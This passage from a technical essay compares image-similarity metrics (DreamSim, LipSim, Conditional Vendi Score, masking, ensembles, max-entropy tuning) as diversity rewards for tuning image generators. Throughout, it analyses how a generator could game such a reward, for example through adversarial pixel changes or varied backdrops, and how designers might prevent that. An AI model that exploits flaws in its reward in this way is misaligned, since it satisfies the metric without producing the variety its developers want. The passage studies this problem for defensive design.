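1 + r / √(r² + 4σ²)

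where σ sets the distance at which pictures start to count as distinct. The score is 1 for identical pictures and approaches 2 as they move apart. Whether an efficient measure exists for distances of every kind is still an open question.

The axioms don't address surface changes, because they apply only after an embedding has supplied the distances. Under monotonicity, a score must rise if a new backdrop increases one distance and reduces none. For two retriever images 0.15 apart, Ban and colleagues' formula gives 1.60 at σ = 0.1 and 1.07 at σ = 1. A larger σ reduces the credit for the backdrop but never removes it, and it also reduces the credit for a new pose at a similar distance.

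### Small perturbations and certified metrics

A metric can be insensitive to a change in ordinary pictures but sensitive to the same change in unusual ones. Greyscale conversion removes hue by construction, but an encoder such as DINO learns its tolerance of colour shifts from examples, so an optimiser may find pictures where that tolerance fails.

In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) tested DreamSim and its three component encoders with adversarial attacks, which search for tiny pixel changes that alter a network's output as much as possible. In their examples, the altered picture looks identical to the original, but the DreamSim distance between them is as large as the distance between the original and a picture of something else. A diversity bonus based on that distance would reward differences that people can't see.

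Such patterns would be harder for a generator to exploit than for an attacker. The attacker works on one picture at a time and uses the metric's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel. A generator trained with GRPO gets only scores for its finished pictures and has to learn to produce the pattern itself. However, Jena and colleagues describe tuning methods that pass the reward's gradient back through the generator. If one of those methods used a DreamSim bonus, the generator would get much the same information as the attacker, so the risk would probably be higher.

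LipSim is a similarity metric with a guarantee against small perturbations. Ghazanfari and colleagues first trained a new network to imitate DreamSim's embeddings, then fine-tuned it on the human judgments that DreamSim's developers had used. The network's design ensures that its output never changes by more than its input does, a property called 1-Lipschitz. When the embeddings also have length 1, the cosine distance d satisfies

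|d(x₁, x₂) − d(x₁ + δ, x₂)| ≤ ‖δ‖

Here δ is the change to the first picture, and ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A small enough change therefore can't produce a large diversity bonus.

The bound is far too loose to limit how much a new background can change the distance. A 224-by-224 colour picture contains 150,528 pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, and a new background changes half of them by 0.3 each, ‖δ‖ is about 82. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so the bound excludes no possible value. To guarantee that the distance changes by at most 0.15, the typical pixel change would have to be about 0.0004, or a tenth of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

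LipSim's training also included random changes in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation to reduce the network's bias towards colour. That may make it less sensitive to recolouring, but the certificate depends only on the size of a pixel change. A certified metric would protect a diversity bonus from invisible noise but not from the retriever's eight backdrops, which would need another solution.

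### Conditioning on the prompt or on an attribute

The conflict between the two dog designers arises because the embedding is the same for both. A metric that accounts for the purpose could avoid the conflict.

Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, adjust for the prompt. Their score separates variety that comes from differences between prompts from variety that the generator adds. It uses two similarity matrices, K_X for the images and K_T for their prompts, and multiplies them entry by entry:

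Conditional Vendi = exp(H(K_X ∘ K_T / n) − H(K_T / n))

H is the entropy of a matrix's eigenvalues, as in the ordinary Vendi Score, and n is the number of images.

In one example, DALL·E 3 made two sets of pictures of a dog and a bird. The first set showed various breeds under similar prompts, and the second showed the same dog and bird in scenes that the prompts described. The ordinary Vendi Score was higher for the second set, and the conditional score was higher for the first. For a designer who wanted different breeds, the conditional score would rank the sets correctly.

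However, this works only because the prompts named the scenes. In a training group, every image has the same prompt, so every entry of K_T is 1. The entropy of K_T is then zero, and multiplying by K_T entry by entry changes nothing, so the formula reduces to the ordinary Vendi Score and does not discount the differences in backdrop among eight images of retrievers.

Another test by Jalali and colleagues confirms that the score doesn't discount backgrounds by itself. They had Stable Diffusion XL draw up to ten kinds of animal. The conditional score grew with the number of kinds when the prompts didn't name the animal, but rose only slightly when they did. The researchers attribute what the score measured in the second case to the background and other parts of the picture.

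Automatic captions of each picture's backdrop could replace the prompts, so that the score would discount variety that the backdrop explains. But if all eight captions are completely different, both matrices have the same entropy and the score is 1, whether the pictures show one retriever or eight breeds. The group needs repeated backdrops for the score to distinguish these cases. With four backdrops used twice each, identical retrievers would score 1, while a completely different dog in each picture would score 2. These scores are calculated from the formula with idealised similarities, and the method is untested.

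Jalali and colleagues also used the conditional score to guide Stable Diffusion XL during sampling, without retraining it. The average similarity within a batch was 78.0 on a scale of 100, compared with 80.1 under guidance by the ordinary Vendi Score, and the match to the prompt hardly changed. They suggest using the score in training as future work, but caution that it inherits any bias in the embedding.

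Conditioning the embedding on a named attribute is more direct. If the embedding represented only breed, the bonus would not reward putting a dog of the same breed on a beach, and conditioning on colour instead would restore the reward for apples of different colours. This works only if the network responds to the instruction naming the attribute, and PaLI's embeddings largely failed to do so in Albuquerque and colleagues' test. Methods that reward variety in perceived race or gender avoid this problem by using classifiers to label each attribute, but a generator may still exploit the classifiers' errors.

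### Removing colour or background from the metric

If changes of colour moved an embedding e along a single direction u, of length 1, a designer could subtract that component:

e′ = e − (e · u) u

Any movement along u would then earn no bonus. But the CLIP test described earlier showed that hue changes share no single direction, so removing one would leave much of the response to colour. Removing more directions would exclude more of that response, along with any structural information that shares those directions. For example, if two breeds differ by 0.3 along a removed direction and by 0.4 at right angles to it, the distance between them falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

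A trained network can separate features more flexibly than subtraction can. Eppel and colleagues trained one to extract shape from embeddings, and it improved matching in their puzzles but was still far from exact invariance.

Masking removes the background before the picture reaches the encoder. A segmentation network outlines the dog, and the metric replaces everything outside the outline with a plain colour. If the outline and the dog's pixels are the same in two pictures, the distance between them is zero, however much the backgrounds differ.

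Generated pictures rarely meet that condition. Sunset changes the light on the coat as well as the sky, and snow can hide the paws. The segmentation network may also draw a different outline against a different background, and the generator could learn to exploit its mistakes. Masking doesn't remove variation in coat colour, texture or accessories such as a collar or a hat. DreamSim responds to the subject's colours, so changing them would still be an easy way to earn a masked DreamSim bonus. For prompts such as "a village street", there may be no background to remove.

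### Ensembles and changing judges

Averaging several metrics makes the bonus less dependent on the quirks of any one encoder, but the original argument still applies. An average of squared distances is itself a squared distance in a larger embedding, which joins the separate embeddings with suitable weights. If a new backdrop increases the distance under any one metric, it can also increase the average. DreamSim already joins three encoders, and attacks by Ghazanfari and colleagues succeeded against it.

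Taking the smallest of the distances is stricter, because a change is then rewarded only if it affects every metric. With a masked metric and a greyscale metric, a generator would get no credit for changing only the background or only the dog's hue. But it could change both at once. The masked metric would detect the new hue and the greyscale metric would detect the new background, so the smallest distance would be above zero. Excluding this combination requires a single metric that applies the mask and the greyscale conversion together.

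If training switches between encoders at random, independently of the generator, the updates over many steps follow the average of the encoders' rewards or advantages. The generator therefore still has a fixed target, even though the encoder keeps changing. Jena and colleagues similarly show that reward dropout, which randomly disables parts of the reward model during tuning, amounts to maximising a new reward and so doesn't prevent collapse.

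Developers could instead update the metric as the generator changes. They could collect pictures that earn a high bonus, ask people whether the pictures differ in breed, pose or viewpoint, and retrain the metric on the answers. This could stop the metric from rewarding varied backdrops, though only after the generator had started producing them. The generator might then vary collars or coat texture, and each round of retraining would need new labels. People would also have to judge the attributes that matter for each prompt. Otherwise, the retrained metric would ignore backdrops even when the detector's designer needs them to vary.

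### Rewarding variety without an encoder

*Provable Maximum Entropy Manifold Exploration via Diffusion Models* (De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that doesn't use an image encoder. It tunes a diffusion model to spread its probability as evenly as possible over the pictures that the original model can make. In the first round of tuning, the reward for a picture x is −log p_base(x), so pictures that the original model rarely makes get a higher reward. The method doesn't need to calculate p_base(x), because the diffusion model already estimates the gradient of its logarithm for denoising. A KL penalty keeps the tuned model within the range of the original.

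This removes the incentive to exploit a particular encoder, but it rewards rarity, which isn't the same as structural variation. If the base model seldom puts a retriever on a salt flat, that picture earns a high reward even when the dog and its pose are ordinary. Whether the model represents pictures as pixels or as latents also affects which differences earn the most reward, because stretching some coordinates more than others can change which of two distributions counts as more spread out.
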